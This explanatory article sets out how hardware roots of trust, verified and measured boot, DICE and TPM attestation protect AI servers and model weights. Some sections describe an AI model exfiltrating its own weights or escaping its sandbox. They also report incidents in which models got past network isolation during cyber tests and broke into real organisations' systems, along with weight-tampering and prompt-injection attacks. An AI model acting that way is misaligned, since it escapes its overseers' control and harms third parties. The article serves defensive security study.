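# Hardware roots of trust as a defence when software controls on AI systems can be bypassed

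## What is a hardware root of trust?

A hardware root of trust is a small part of a computer's silicon that the rest of the machine relies on without checking it. Every other check on the machine starts from it. Phones, laptops and servers commonly contain one. It keeps cryptographic keys away from ordinary programs. It can also stop a device from starting with software that its maker or owner never approved, and give other computers evidence of what the device is running. Engineers developed the idea to protect ordinary computers from malware. It is relevant to AI because AI models also run on servers, where an attacker may control much of the software.

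Suppose a company wants to run a model it has trained on a rented server in someone else's data centre. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The company therefore sends the file encrypted and withholds the key until it has decided whether the server is in the state the cloud provider promised, with the right firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware), the right operating system and no extra software running beneath it. The company can't inspect the server in person, and asking it over the network is little use, because a server under an intruder's control can return the same answer as a clean one.

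*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes a better arrangement, in which the customer's programs receive their encryption keys only after proof that the platform is in a trusted state and complies with policy. It is hard to find a proof that a clean server can send but an intruder on the same server cannot.

### Why nothing checks the first link

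Suppose the company asks for a virus scan. The scanner reads files through the operating system's kernel, so a compromised kernel can supply clean copies. The company could then ask for a check of the kernel, but the firmware that loaded the kernel can also carry malware. Bartock and colleagues give the example of LoJax, discovered in 2018, which infected the start-up firmware, survived reinstallation of the operating system and was invisible to standard virus scans. Osborn and Challener write in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* that "software cannot effectively verify itself", and they trace the industry's move to hardware to this flaw and to the malware of the late 1990s.

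Every check therefore relies on something lower down, and the lowest level is the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the main standards in this area, defines roots of trust in *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". The word "trusted" here acknowledges a weakness more than it praises the part, because nothing else on the machine will detect its failure.

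The choice of a root can still rest on evidence. According to the Trusted Computing Group, nobody can determine from a running machine whether its root is behaving properly, but people can know how the manufacturer built it, and independent evaluators can examine and certify the design. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), also written for NIST, puts the responsibility on the vendor and lists the usual precautions. Vendors make the root unchangeable, or make it accept only changes that it has first verified. They often run it in isolation, or have it finish its work before any other software can interfere.

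It also helps to specify what a component is trusted to do. Segall's *TPM 101*, a set of training slides, explains that trust is always trust to do something in particular: one trusts an electrician to repair wires, but not to update a bank account. Similarly, a chip that protects keys well may be unable to detect a bug in the operating system running above it.

The root of trust is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure would break a given security guarantee. This base is fairly small if the guarantee is that a server started with approved firmware. A guarantee that nobody on the machine can copy the weights normally also depends on the kernel, the firmware of the graphics processors and quite possibly the program that serves the model, and one serious bug in any of these can break it. Much hardware security work aims to reduce the number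 of components that this second guarantee depends on, for instance with trusted execution environments, which are regions of a processor that the hardware shields even from the operating system.

### The layers of an AI server

From top to bottom, a server that runs a model for customers looks roughly like this.

| Layer | What it does | Controls that sit there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Produces text, code and requests to use tools | Trained refusals; filters on inputs and outputs |
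| Application and sandbox | Runs the model and carries out its requests | Limits on the files, commands and network addresses within the model's reach |
| Operating system kernel | Shares out memory, files and devices among programs | Permissions; separation between programs |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into several virtual machines | Separation between customers |
| Firmware and management controller | Start the hardware; let administrators control the server remotely | Signature checks on start-up code and updates |
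| Silicon | Executes everything above | The root of trust; hardware limits on access to memory |

In an ordinary server, software at one layer can generally read or alter what runs in the layers above it. An intruder who controls the kernel can therefore bypass the model's refusals by reading or altering its weights in memory.

The firmware row covers the most components. Regenscheid writes that some systems contain "tens or hundreds" of small controllers, each with its own programmable firmware, in the network card, the disks and sometimes even the power supply and fans. The management controller is a separate small computer on the server's board. It is designed to work whether or not an operating system is running, which is also why its firmware matters so much. Regenscheid also lists graphics processors (GPUs), but mainly as the part of a PC that drives the display. On an AI server, the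 GPU holds the model's weights and does most of the computing.

Because different companies make a server's parts, one root of trust may not be enough for the whole machine, and servers often have several. Regenscheid notes that a disk controller may need its own root of trust alongside the main processor's, and a device without one can depend on another device that has one.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

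Nearly everything a root of trust does comes down to two pieces of cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A chip can therefore recognise an operating system of several gigabytes by storing only a 32-byte hash. Specialists call computing this hash "measuring" the software, though the hash does not show whether the software is any good.

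A hash identifies one exact file, so a stored hash won't match the new firmware that a manufacturer issues every few months. Digital signatures solve this problem. The manufacturer generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in every device. For each release, it computes a signature from the file's hash and the private key. The device then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. Anyone can safely read the public key, because it can't be used to make signatures. But attackers must not be able to replace it, because an attacker who swaps in their own public key can sign any firmware they like and the device will accept it.

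The device therefore has to hold the public key, or something equivalent, in a protected place. Regenscheid describes a variant in which the device stores only a hash of the public key. The update includes the full key, which the device hashes and compares with the stored value. If they match, the device uses the key to check the signature.

A valid signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since. If a thief gets the private key, devices will accept the thief's malware as genuine, so Regenscheid asks for a way to recover from a compromised key. A manufacturer can also, in good faith, sign firmware that has a serious security flaw, and the signature will still be valid.

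### The jobs of a root of trust

The Trusted Computing Group requires three roots of trust in a machine, for measurement, storage and reporting. Regenscheid's list adds verification, update and recovery. On most PCs and servers, different components do different jobs.

Measurement begins at power-on. The main processor starts with a fixed first set of instructions, which identify themselves and hash the next piece of firmware before it runs. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on, forming a chain of trust. The hashes then need storage where later software can't quietly rewrite them. On most machines, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with memory that only it can access, provides this storage. The TPM also protects private keys, and it can allow a key to be used only if the recorded hashes have particular values. The Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust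 (RoT)?* explains that keys are kept there because hackers often target system software.

To report the recorded hashes, the TPM signs a digest of them with a key that it protects. This signed report is called an attestation. The company with the secret model compares the attestation with the values it expects and sends the decryption key only if they match. An intruder in the operating system can request an attestation but cannot forge one, provided the TPM and the first instructions are sound. The company also needs to know that the TPM is genuine and belongs to this particular server, and manufacturers issue certificates for both.

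The mechanisms described so far do not prevent bad software from running. The Trusted Computing Group states that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. Blocking software requires verification, in which each stage checks a signature and runs the next stage only if the signature is valid. Verification enforces the choices of whoever installed the public key, usually the manufacturer or the cloud provider, while attestation lets a tenant apply its own standard.

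Update and recovery address a different threat, sabotage, since an attack on firmware can leave a machine permanently unusable. NIST Special Publication 800-193 (Regenscheid, final version May 2018) organises its guidelines around three principles: protecting firmware and its critical settings from unauthorised change, detecting changes that happen anyway, and restoring a good version. People who talk about "resilient" firmware are usually referring to this document.

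Regenscheid's guidelines distinguish between authentic and authorised updates. An update is authentic if it comes from the manufacturer, and authorised if the machine's owner has permitted it. Old firmware still carries a valid signature even when it has known vulnerabilities, so a device may also need to check version numbers. Recovery can also reintroduce a vulnerability. If the recovery policy names the version that the attacker has just exploited, the machine restores the same flaw and the attack can start again. The guidelines limit recovery to firmware code and critical data, so it does not undo the theft of model weights.

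### Where it sits

NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) explains that roots of trust are built in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with the functions they provide, though "hardware" can mean several things.

The simplest form of hardware root of trust is start-up code in read-only memory, which the factory fixes in the chip and later software cannot rewrite. Apple's *Hardware security overview* describes the Boot ROM in its devices this way. Chips with such code usually also have fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer can set once and never reset. These typically hold a secret unique to the chip or the hash of a public key. Bartock and colleagues point out that an immutable root carries the risk that nobody can patch it, whereas an attacker can overwrite a root that exists only in firmware. They advise keeping the root as small as possible, so that there is less to get wrong.

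A TPM is often a separate chip with its own processor and memory, connected to the rest of the computer by a slow link. The Trusted Computing Group also accepts a TPM that is a program on the main processor, running in a special mode with memory that the hardware reserves for it. Both versions support the same commands, but the second has a larger trusted computing base because it shares a processor with the software it has to withstand.

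Four designs come up often:

- Google's Titan is a separate chip that sits between a server's boot flash, the memory that holds its start-up firmware, and the parts that boot from it, including the management controller and the main processor, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*.
- OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that, as Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March, has reached commercial Chromebooks, with Google's data centres due to follow later in the year.
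- Caliptra is an open design for a block inside data-centre processors and GPUs, and CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project, names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as its founders.
- The Secure Enclave is a subsystem of Apple's chips with a Boot ROM of its own, which Apple designed to keep user data safe even after an attacker compromises the main kernel, as Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains.

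### Four attackers

How much any of this is worth depends on who is attacking, and for an AI server there are four cases to keep apart.

Roots of trust work best against a remote intruder, who enters over the network through a software flaw and then works down into the lower layers of the system. Code in read-only memory and values in fuses stay the same however much of the operating system the intruder controls. If the intruder alters the firmware, a sound chain of trust will expose the change at the next restart.

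A malicious cloud operator or administrator starts from a much stronger position because they already have valid passwords, control of the hypervisor and access to the management controller. Bartock and colleagues observe that moving to the cloud reduces customers' visibility and control and brings in outside administrators. Attestation is useful here because the signing key is inside a chip and the operator does not have it. However, the operator can also reach the hardware in person, and so can become the next kind of attacker, one with physical access.

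Someone with physical access can read memory modules directly or replace a component with a doctored one, possibly before the server reaches the data centre. Hardware roots of trust offer weaker guarantees against such attacks. The Trusted Computing Group says the storage and reporting functions of a TPM should resist all software attacks, but only those physical attacks implied by the chip's protection profile, the specification for its security evaluation. Regenscheid warns that a device that lets someone on site install firmware without the usual signature is vulnerable to rogue administrators, but he does not cover physical security measures such as locks and guards.

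The remaining attacker is an AI model that is itself the approved program. The company meant to load this exact file, the hash matches, every signature is valid, and the attestation is accurate. Once running, the model tries to send its own weights elsewhere or get out of its sandbox. The root of trust has not failed, because it was only meant to establish which program started, and a hash of the weights does not show what the model will do with a given request. The hardware can still keep certain things out of the model's reach, such as the signing key in the TPM and the start-up code in read-only memory, but it has no basis for blocking anything the model does with the access its owner gave it.

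## Why are controls higher in the software stack easier to bypass?

Most of the controls that AI companies put on a model sit near the top of the server: trained refusals, filters, sandboxes. The argument for moving some protection down into hardware starts from the claim that controls up there are the easiest to bypass. That claim bundles together five premises, and some hold up much better than others:

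- Software at a lower layer can read and change everything above it.
- An attacker can alter the upper layers while they run, after every check has passed.
- The upper layers contain far more code, and so more flaws.
- The upper layers take in more input from strangers.
- A model's refusals are learned tendencies, while lower layers can enforce rules.

### Control from below

The premise about lower layers is the most solid because it follows from how processors handle memory. Each program on a server uses its own private numbering of memory locations. The kernel keeps the tables that translate those numbers into physical locations on the memory chips, and the processor stops ordinary programs from editing the tables. A program can't read its neighbour's memory because none of its own numbers translate to those locations. But the kernel can map any location for itself, including the ones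 that hold a model's weights. A hypervisor keeps a second set of tables beneath the kernel's and has the same power over the kernel. A program has no reliable way to notice that a lower layer is reading its memory, for the same reason that a virus scanner can't expose a compromised kernel.

A control therefore depends on its own layer and every layer beneath it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance per year of breaking each of a server's six layers, independently. A control in the silicon has a 95% chance of surviving the year. A control in the model survives only if all six layers hold, which has a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Real break-ins aren't independent, since an intruder who breaks one layer often goes on to break the next, and this narrows the gap somewhat. Using the same 5% for every layer is a worse assumption, as the code sizes below suggest.

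The rule also has exceptions. Some parts of a server don't fit into a single order of layers. The management controller, for example, has its own processor and memory, and whether it can reach the main memory depends on the board's design and settings. Engineers designed trusted execution environments specifically to be an exception, and NVIDIA promotes them as a way to keep model weights from administrators, hypervisors and host operating systems.

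The premise also assumes that the attacker has already broken in. Most remote intruders start near the top of the stack, where the network connections are, and need a flaw in each boundary to move down. An attacker who can get past a model's refusals by rewording the question doesn't need to attack the kernel.

### Changing a model after the checks

Weights are exposed while a model runs because they have to sit in memory in a form the GPU can calculate with. Most security checks happen earlier, when software loads. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the same gap inside the Linux kernel, where a checker examines certain add-on programs only once, when they load. Monitoring tools that rely on these programs can give false readings if an attacker has compromised them.

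In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium, working with the chipmaker NVIDIA, demonstrated what an attacker can do in that gap. CNN first reported the demonstration in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), which presented it as an attack on the hardware beneath major AI models. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the targets more precisely as infrastructure such as the firmware and software of the computers that run the models.

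The researchers remotely altered a model's weights. According to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, one change raised the probability that the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. Eclypsium also warned in its report that a small change could make a model that writes software choose an unsafe component or weaken the checks a program uses to confirm that it has reached the right server.

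The attack assumes that the attacker already controls something that can write to the memory where the model runs. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report as attributing the danger to "a sufficiently privileged component", which can change the model in memory after the normal verification steps have finished. Geller names the host machine, with its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of the damage an attacker can do after breaking in, but much weaker evidence of how hard it is to break in.

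Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, on Eclypsium's own site, that traditional security controls can miss such a compromise. This is plausible because those tools mostly monitor files, programs and network traffic. Here the file on disk stays the same, its hash still matches, and a wrong answer is sent over the network in the same way as a right one.

Some other checks could catch the change. An operator could rehash the weights in memory and compare the result with the original hash, provided the hashing runs somewhere the intruder can't control. The operator could also ask the model a fixed set of questions every few minutes and check whether its answers have changed, but a test with no questions about Taiwan would probably miss a change that affected only those answers. Hashes recorded at start-up would expose replaced firmware, but not an intruder who exploited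 a flaw in a kernel that had started up correctly. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a framework from MITRE, an American research organisation, that therefore treats the state of the running system as a separate layer to check, in addition to the hardware and the loaded software.

Eclypsium sells a platform that inspects hardware and firmware in AI data centres, so it gains from alarm about their security. Less than a year before the demonstration, it also announced that it was joining NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). Still, 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. The mechanism is also not unusual. NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block them. Both companies can be right, because the protections only help on servers where the operator has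 turned them on.

Attackers can also change weights in memory without privileged software. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory. One bit can have this effect because computers store fractions using an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's highest bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then dominates the rest of the calculation.

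The premise about running software is therefore true, but it applies to anything in writable memory, including most firmware while it runs. Whether anyone can rewrite a control matters more here than how high it sits in the stack.

### Counting the code

More code generally means more mistakes. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a set of slides from the firmware security company Binarly, gives figures showing that the stack does not get simpler towards the bottom. UEFI, in the last row, is the standard type of start-up firmware on PCs and servers.

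| Software | Lines of assembly | Lines of C |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, a compact database | 438,000 | 183,000 |
| Linux kernel 6.18, default configuration | 19.9 million | 6.5 million |
| Management controller firmware | 25.9 million | 8.9 million |
| Laptop UEFI firmware | 30.1 million | 7.1 million |

Binarly based these line counts on finished machine code, not on the source code that programmers wrote. It used a tool called IDA Pro to convert the machine code into assembly language (roughly one line per processor instruction) and into an approximation of the programming language C, then counted the lines with a program called scc. This method can measure firmware whose source code the vendor keeps private, but it distorts the totals. UEFI firmware consists of many separate modules, which often carry their own copies of the same library code, and the count includes every copy. Which of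 the two kinds of firmware has more lines also depends on which column one reads.

The kernel figure is biased in the other direction, because a default configuration leaves out many drivers that a real GPU server would load. The management controller's total also includes a complete kernel of its own. After allowing for these differences, firmware is at least in the same size range as the kernel and about 40 times the size of SQLite.

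Moving a control down the stack removes only part of the code it depends on. With the laptop figure as a rough stand-in for a server's start-up firmware, a control just above the kernel depends on about 22.5 million lines, by the C count, in the kernel, the start-up firmware and the management controller. Moving it to just below the kernel removes 6.5 million of those lines and leaves 16 million, or 71%. The remaining code is not especially good. Matrosov and Pagani found at least one high-severity vulnerability in 98% of the firmware released in 2025, although the average number per release is falling. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own team found 18 vulnerabilities in management controller firmware and built nine working exploits.

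A root of trust contains less code than the software stack as a whole, although not every layer is smaller than the one above it. Its small size has little to do with its depth. Start-up code that fits in a chip's read-only memory is short enough for a few people to read in full, several times. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can't change the stored code. The start-up code also accepts few inputs, perhaps just a firmware image and a signature at power-on, whereas a management controller has to accept logins, commands and updates over a network for years. Moving a control down the stack therefore helps to the extent that the control ends up in something small and fixed that accepts few inputs. Moving it to the management controller probably helps very little.

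### Input from strangers

A public chatbot has to read whatever people send it and, if it can browse, whatever is on the pages it opens. An ordinary program can keep its instructions separate from the data it works on, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and has to infer which parts are instructions it should follow. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* describes a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning arguing that this weakness makes language models impossible to secure fully. In the paper's experiments, exploiting the weakness got popular models to reveal information they had been trained to withhold.

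Firmware also handles untrusted input, though less of it. According to Matrosov and Pagani, most UEFI firmware contains code for decoding images, because vendors let customers change the logo that appears at start-up. When testers gave this code malformed images, it crashed within seconds. The logo can come from a disk that the operating system can write to, so an intruder in the operating system can supply input to the firmware.

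For a sandbox, the main source of untrusted input is the model inside it. Two companies disclosed serious sandbox failures in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during July tests of their hacking ability, several models circumvented the controls that isolated them from the internet. The models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

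Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth in September. In the three July cases, the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, so they reached the internet without breaking out of anything.

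These incidents fit the layering argument for hardware controls only loosely, because neither began with an attacker in a lower layer. OpenAI's models first moved laterally, through a service that the sandboxes had permission to use, and only later gained administrator access to a cluster that supported virtual machines. Anthropic's models used a connection that nobody had closed. A root of trust would not have blocked either route, because both ran through software and settings that the companies had approved.

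### Tendencies and rules

A kernel decides whether to allow access to a file by comparing the user's identity with the file's permissions, and the wording of a request does not affect the result. A language model has no such check. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and safety training adjusts its weights to make refusals very likely after certain requests. If a harmful request gets through one time in a thousand and each attempt is independent, someone who tries a thousand times has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

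Refusals can also disappear without an attacker. When developers shrink an open model to fit a low-power device, they often skip some of its internal layers to save memory. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside found that some of those layers were essential for preventing unsafe answers (UCR, 2025). Retraining fixed much of the problem, helping the model block dangerous prompts even with layers missing. Such retraining is worth doing, but it makes refusals more reliable without guaranteeing them.

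Most people who work with language models find this premise clearly right, but it supports the case for hardware less than the other premises do. Hardware can stop an intruder from editing the weights that produce a model's refusals, but it doesn't make those refusals fail less often. Software near the top of the stack can also enforce rules. For example, a sandbox can permit connections to only three named addresses, whatever the model writes. OpenAI's experience shows that the implementation of a rule can be flawed, but an engineer can at least find the flaw and fix it.

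### The industry's version

Companies that sell security hardware also make this argument. SiliconANGLE's *From silicon to endpoint* (2025) quotes JR Balaji, a product director at AMD, which sells processors with a built-in root of trust: "Software protecting software is good, but hardware protecting software is even better." Rick Martinez, a vice president at Dell, which sells PCs containing these processors, took part in the same conversation, and the article advises companies to put security first when they replace their computers. *Security in the Age of AI* (Gupta, 2026) makes a similar case on behalf of Lattice Semiconductor, which also sells roots of trust, and adds that attacking hardware typically requires physical access, specialised equipment and deep expertise.

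These sources all profit if readers agree that hardware protection is better, but the claim is partly correct. Martinez points out that sophisticated attackers can switch off older security software. They can do this because the software depends on a lower layer, the operating system, which they control. A separate chip that holds a signing key or blocks unsigned firmware does not depend on that operating system, so hardware protection is better for jobs that a chip can do by itself.

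In sales pitches, "hardware" often includes the millions of lines of firmware that run on it. Gupta's point about physical access is fair for read-only memory and fuses, but it applies poorly to the rest of a server. Eclypsium changed a model's weights remotely, and NVIDIA's own staff were able to build nine exploits for management controllers.

Hardware cannot replace some of what filters and refusals do. Blocking dangerous medical advice requires interpreting the text, but a GPU performs the same kinds of multiplication whether the model tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home or to call an ambulance.

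## How does a root of trust check what a machine is running?

Hardware can establish which software a machine started with, but it can't evaluate a model's advice. One method, verified boot, blocks any software that lacks a valid signature. Another, measured boot, lets all software run but records it in a log that later software can't edit. Many servers use both.

The company in the earlier example keeps its encrypted model weights on a rented server and the decryption key with a key service, a program on its own machines. When the server starts, it runs release 8 of its start-up firmware, then a boot loader (a small program that finds and loads the operating system), then an operating system image that includes the program serving the model. The server then requests the key, and the key service has to decide whether to send it.

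### Verified boot, stage by stage

The start-up code in read-only memory has to decide whether the next piece of code, which sits in rewritable flash memory, may run. For Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, CHIPS Alliance sets out this check in twelve steps in version 2.0 of its specification, from July 2025. Slightly simplified, the read-only code does the following:

1. It hashes the list of vendor keys that comes with the firmware and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses. If they differ, start-up fails.
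2. It confirms that the key in use is on the list and that no fuse marks it as revoked.
3. It checks two signatures on the firmware's header, one by the vendor and one by the machine's owner.
4. It compares the firmware's table of contents with a hash in the header, then hashes each piece of firmware and compares it with the table.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.

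The signatures cover only the header, but that is enough to detect changes to the firmware. If an attacker changes one byte of the firmware, its hash no longer matches the one in the table of contents. If the attacker corrects the table, the table no longer matches the header, and correcting the header invalidates the signatures.

Storing a hash also saves fuses. One of the public keys Caliptra supports, for a newer type of signature meant to withstand quantum computers, is 2,592 bytes long. The hash takes up 48 bytes, however many keys are on the list.

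Firmware that passes its check then checks the next piece in the same general way. Secure Boot is the industry standard for these later stages on PCs and servers with UEFI firmware. The firmware holds a list of accepted public keys and checks the boot loader's signature before running it, and the boot loader normally checks the kernel. If an intruder has altered the boot loader on the example server, the signature check fails and the server stops before running the altered code, so it never sends a request to the key service.

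In one of Caliptra's two modes, CHIPS Alliance leaves the later checks to the chipmaker's own code. A buyer who knows that a processor contains Caliptra therefore still has to ask which checks Caliptra itself performs.

### Old software with valid signatures

An intruder who can't forge a signature may be able to reuse an old one. Suppose release 7 of the firmware had a serious flaw, which release 8 fixed. The vendor's signature on release 7 is still valid, so the intruder can reinstall release 7 and exploit the flaw.

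The security version number prevents this. Under the Caliptra specification, the chip must refuse firmware whose number is below the counter in the fuses, even if its signature is valid. Suppose release 7 has the number 3 and release 8 has the number 4. Release 7 can still start until the operator moves the counter to 4 by burning another fuse. After that, it can't start on that chip again, because nobody can restore a burnt fuse.

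Operators have a good reason to wait, because if release 8 makes servers crash, they will want to go back to release 7. CHIPS Alliance describes control over such rollbacks as critical for the largest cloud companies. This is why the security version number is separate from the release number. If release 9 only adds features, it can keep security version number 4, and the operator can move freely between releases 8 and 9.

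The counter can also reach its maximum. CHIPS Alliance requires that maximum to be at least 64 and expects vendors to raise the counter sparingly. A vendor that raised it every month would use up 64 steps in five years and four months.

Caliptra's CHIPS Alliance documentation also lists a one-bit fuse that turns the version check off, for machines where another component manages versions. A company renting the server can't see from outside how the operator has set that fuse.

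### Measured boot

Measured boot makes such facts visible. Each stage measures the next one before running it and submits the result to a register in the TPM. The register is at zero when the machine starts, and every submission changes it by the same rule:

**new register value = hash(old register value ‖ measurement of the next stage)**

The sign ‖ means the two values are written one after the other. *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* (Haab, 2025) gives this formula and explains that software can change the register only through this operation, called extending. No command lets the caller set the register to a chosen value.

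Real registers typically hold 256 bits or more, so this example uses a toy hash that is easier to follow. The hash writes two three-digit numbers one after the other, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder. The example measurements are 412 for firmware release 8, 305 for the boot loader and 871 for the operating system image.

- The read-only code measures the firmware: 000412 leaves 412.
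- The firmware measures the boot loader: 412305 leaves 544.
- The boot loader measures the operating system: 544871 leaves 509.

The company can do the same arithmetic in advance, so it expects 509.

Suppose an intruder has altered the boot loader, which changes its measurement to 730, and the server measures software without blocking any of it. The register goes from 412 to 969. The altered loader then measures the unchanged operating system, and the register ends at 787.

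The loader can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the loader ran. When the loader's first instruction executes, the register already holds 969. The loader does control what goes in next, and with the toy hash it could hide this by submitting 593 as the measurement of the operating system, which brings the register to exactly 509. A real hash function prevents this because the best known way to hit a chosen 256-bit value is to guess, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits. Arthur and Challener's *Platform Configuration Registers* likewise explains that nobody can remove a measurement because the hash works in only one direction.

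An altered loader can still falsify the record of later stages. It could start a doctored operating system and submit 871, the measurement of the genuine one. The register would again end at 787, so the company would know something was wrong but couldn't rely on any entry after the boot loader's.

A single number doesn't show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements, in this case 412, 730 and 871. The log needs no protection, because if the intruder changes 730 back to 305, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 509, which doesn't match the 787 in the register.

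The method also works for updates that take effect without a restart. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a Caliptra chip that moves from firmware version A to a faulty version B and then to a sound version C. A check of the current version would find only C, even though B may have done damage while it ran. Caliptra therefore keeps one register for the current version and a second, cumulative register that covers every version since power-on. Malicious code in B could have altered some measurements in Caliptra's working memory, but it could not have removed B from the cumulative register.

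### DICE: a different secret for different software

Not every component has TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* is for designers of components that don't have access to one. The engine in the title, DICE for short, replaces the register with a series of secrets:

**next layer's secret = KDF(current secret, hash of the next layer)**

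A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret and some other data into a new secret. Nobody can work out the original secret from the new one, or predict the new one without the original.

Each chip has its own secret, which only the engine can read. At power-on, the engine combines this secret with the hash of the first firmware, passes the result to that firmware and locks the original secret until the next restart. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and so on. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed specification for such a system, requires each layer to destroy or lock away its own secret before the next layer takes over. In Google's version, the hash covers the next layer's configuration as well as its code.

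If the intruder alters the boot loader, the firmware computes a different hash and passes the loader a different secret. The altered loader can't calculate the genuine loader's secret because that requires the firmware's secret, which is no longer accessible by the time the loader runs. The altered loader and every layer it starts therefore end up with the wrong keys, even if the device never detects the change.

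Each layer's secret yields a pair of signing keys. Each layer signs a certificate that contains the next layer's public key and measurements, and the manufacturer certifies the first key in the series. A verifier can follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the running software, checking each key and reading what started at each step.

If faulty code leaks its layer's secret, patching that code automatically gives a DICE device new keys, because the patched code has a different hash, according to Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification*. Anyone who stole the old secret can still impersonate a device running the old version, so verifiers must stop accepting that version.

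The engine itself gets no such check. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the derived secret does not reflect updates to the engine, so users have to trust it. The engine is small, though, and Google estimates that it takes about 8 KB of read-only memory, not counting the cryptographic functions. Caliptra also uses DICE, and CHIPS Alliance reports that it starts and produces its certificates in less than 200 milliseconds. The certificate format is still changing, and a draft of version 1.3 of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) went out for public review in July.

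### How the server gets the key

The company can use a register or certificate only once it has a reliable copy of the contents. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the usual vocabulary for this exchange. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and its use cases include protecting machine learning models.

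The server is the attester, the machine that produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence against reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software. A relying party acts on the result, in this case by releasing the key or withholding it. The company's key service does both of these last two jobs, as the architecture allows. The exchange could go like this:

1. The server asks for the weight key.
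2. The key service replies with a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The server creates a temporary pair of encryption keys. Its TPM signs a report containing the register value, the challenge and a hash of the temporary public key.
4. The server sends the report, the log, the temporary public key and the TPM's certificate.
5. The key service checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, then compares the register value with its reference values.
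6. If everything matches, it encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it.

The temporary key ties the answer to the machine that produced the report. An eavesdropper who copies all the messages still can't decrypt the last one.

The table shows four requests to the key service. Release 7 of the firmware has the measurement 268, and the server again measures without blocking anything.

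| Situation | After firmware | After boot loader | After operating system | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 412 | 544 | 509 | Send the key |
| Altered boot loader | 412 | 969 | 787 | Refuse, because 787 is not a reference value |
| Release 7 reinstalled | 268 | 112 | 210 | Refuse, if the company has withdrawn 210 |
| Altered boot loader, with an old report sent again | 412 | 969 | 787, but the report gives 509 | Refuse, because the report contains an old challenge |

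The condition in the third row is easy to forget. The correct answer was 210 while release 7 was current, and the key service will keep accepting it until someone removes it from the list. Removing it takes one edit and no change to the fuses, so the company can do it the day it learns of the flaw. But it has to update its servers first, or they will lose access to the weights at their next restart.

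In the fourth row, the intruder has recorded a genuine report from the previous week. Its signature is valid and its register value is correct, but it contains last week's challenge. The intruder can't obtain a new report with the value 509, because the TPM signs the register's current value, which is 787.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a very similar set of cases. One register held a stand-in for an AI model's measurement, and a small program acted as the verifier. The program accepted a fresh report from a machine in the expected state, flagged a changed model measurement and rejected an old report sent in answer to a new challenge. It also rejected a forged record of an AI agent's action attached to a genuine report, because the TPM's signature covered a hash of the original record, much as it covers the temporary key in the example. Sokolov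 used a software imitation of a TPM, so the experiment supports the protocol's logic but provides no evidence about how well a real chip resists attack.

Running such a service for thousands of servers is harder than the example suggests. With three approved firmware releases, two boot loaders and four operating system images, the register can end at 24 acceptable values. If the verifier uses the log, it needs only nine reference values, because it can confirm that the log leads to the signed register value and then look up each entry separately. But every update still adds a reference value, and the verifier will reject a healthy server if one is missing.

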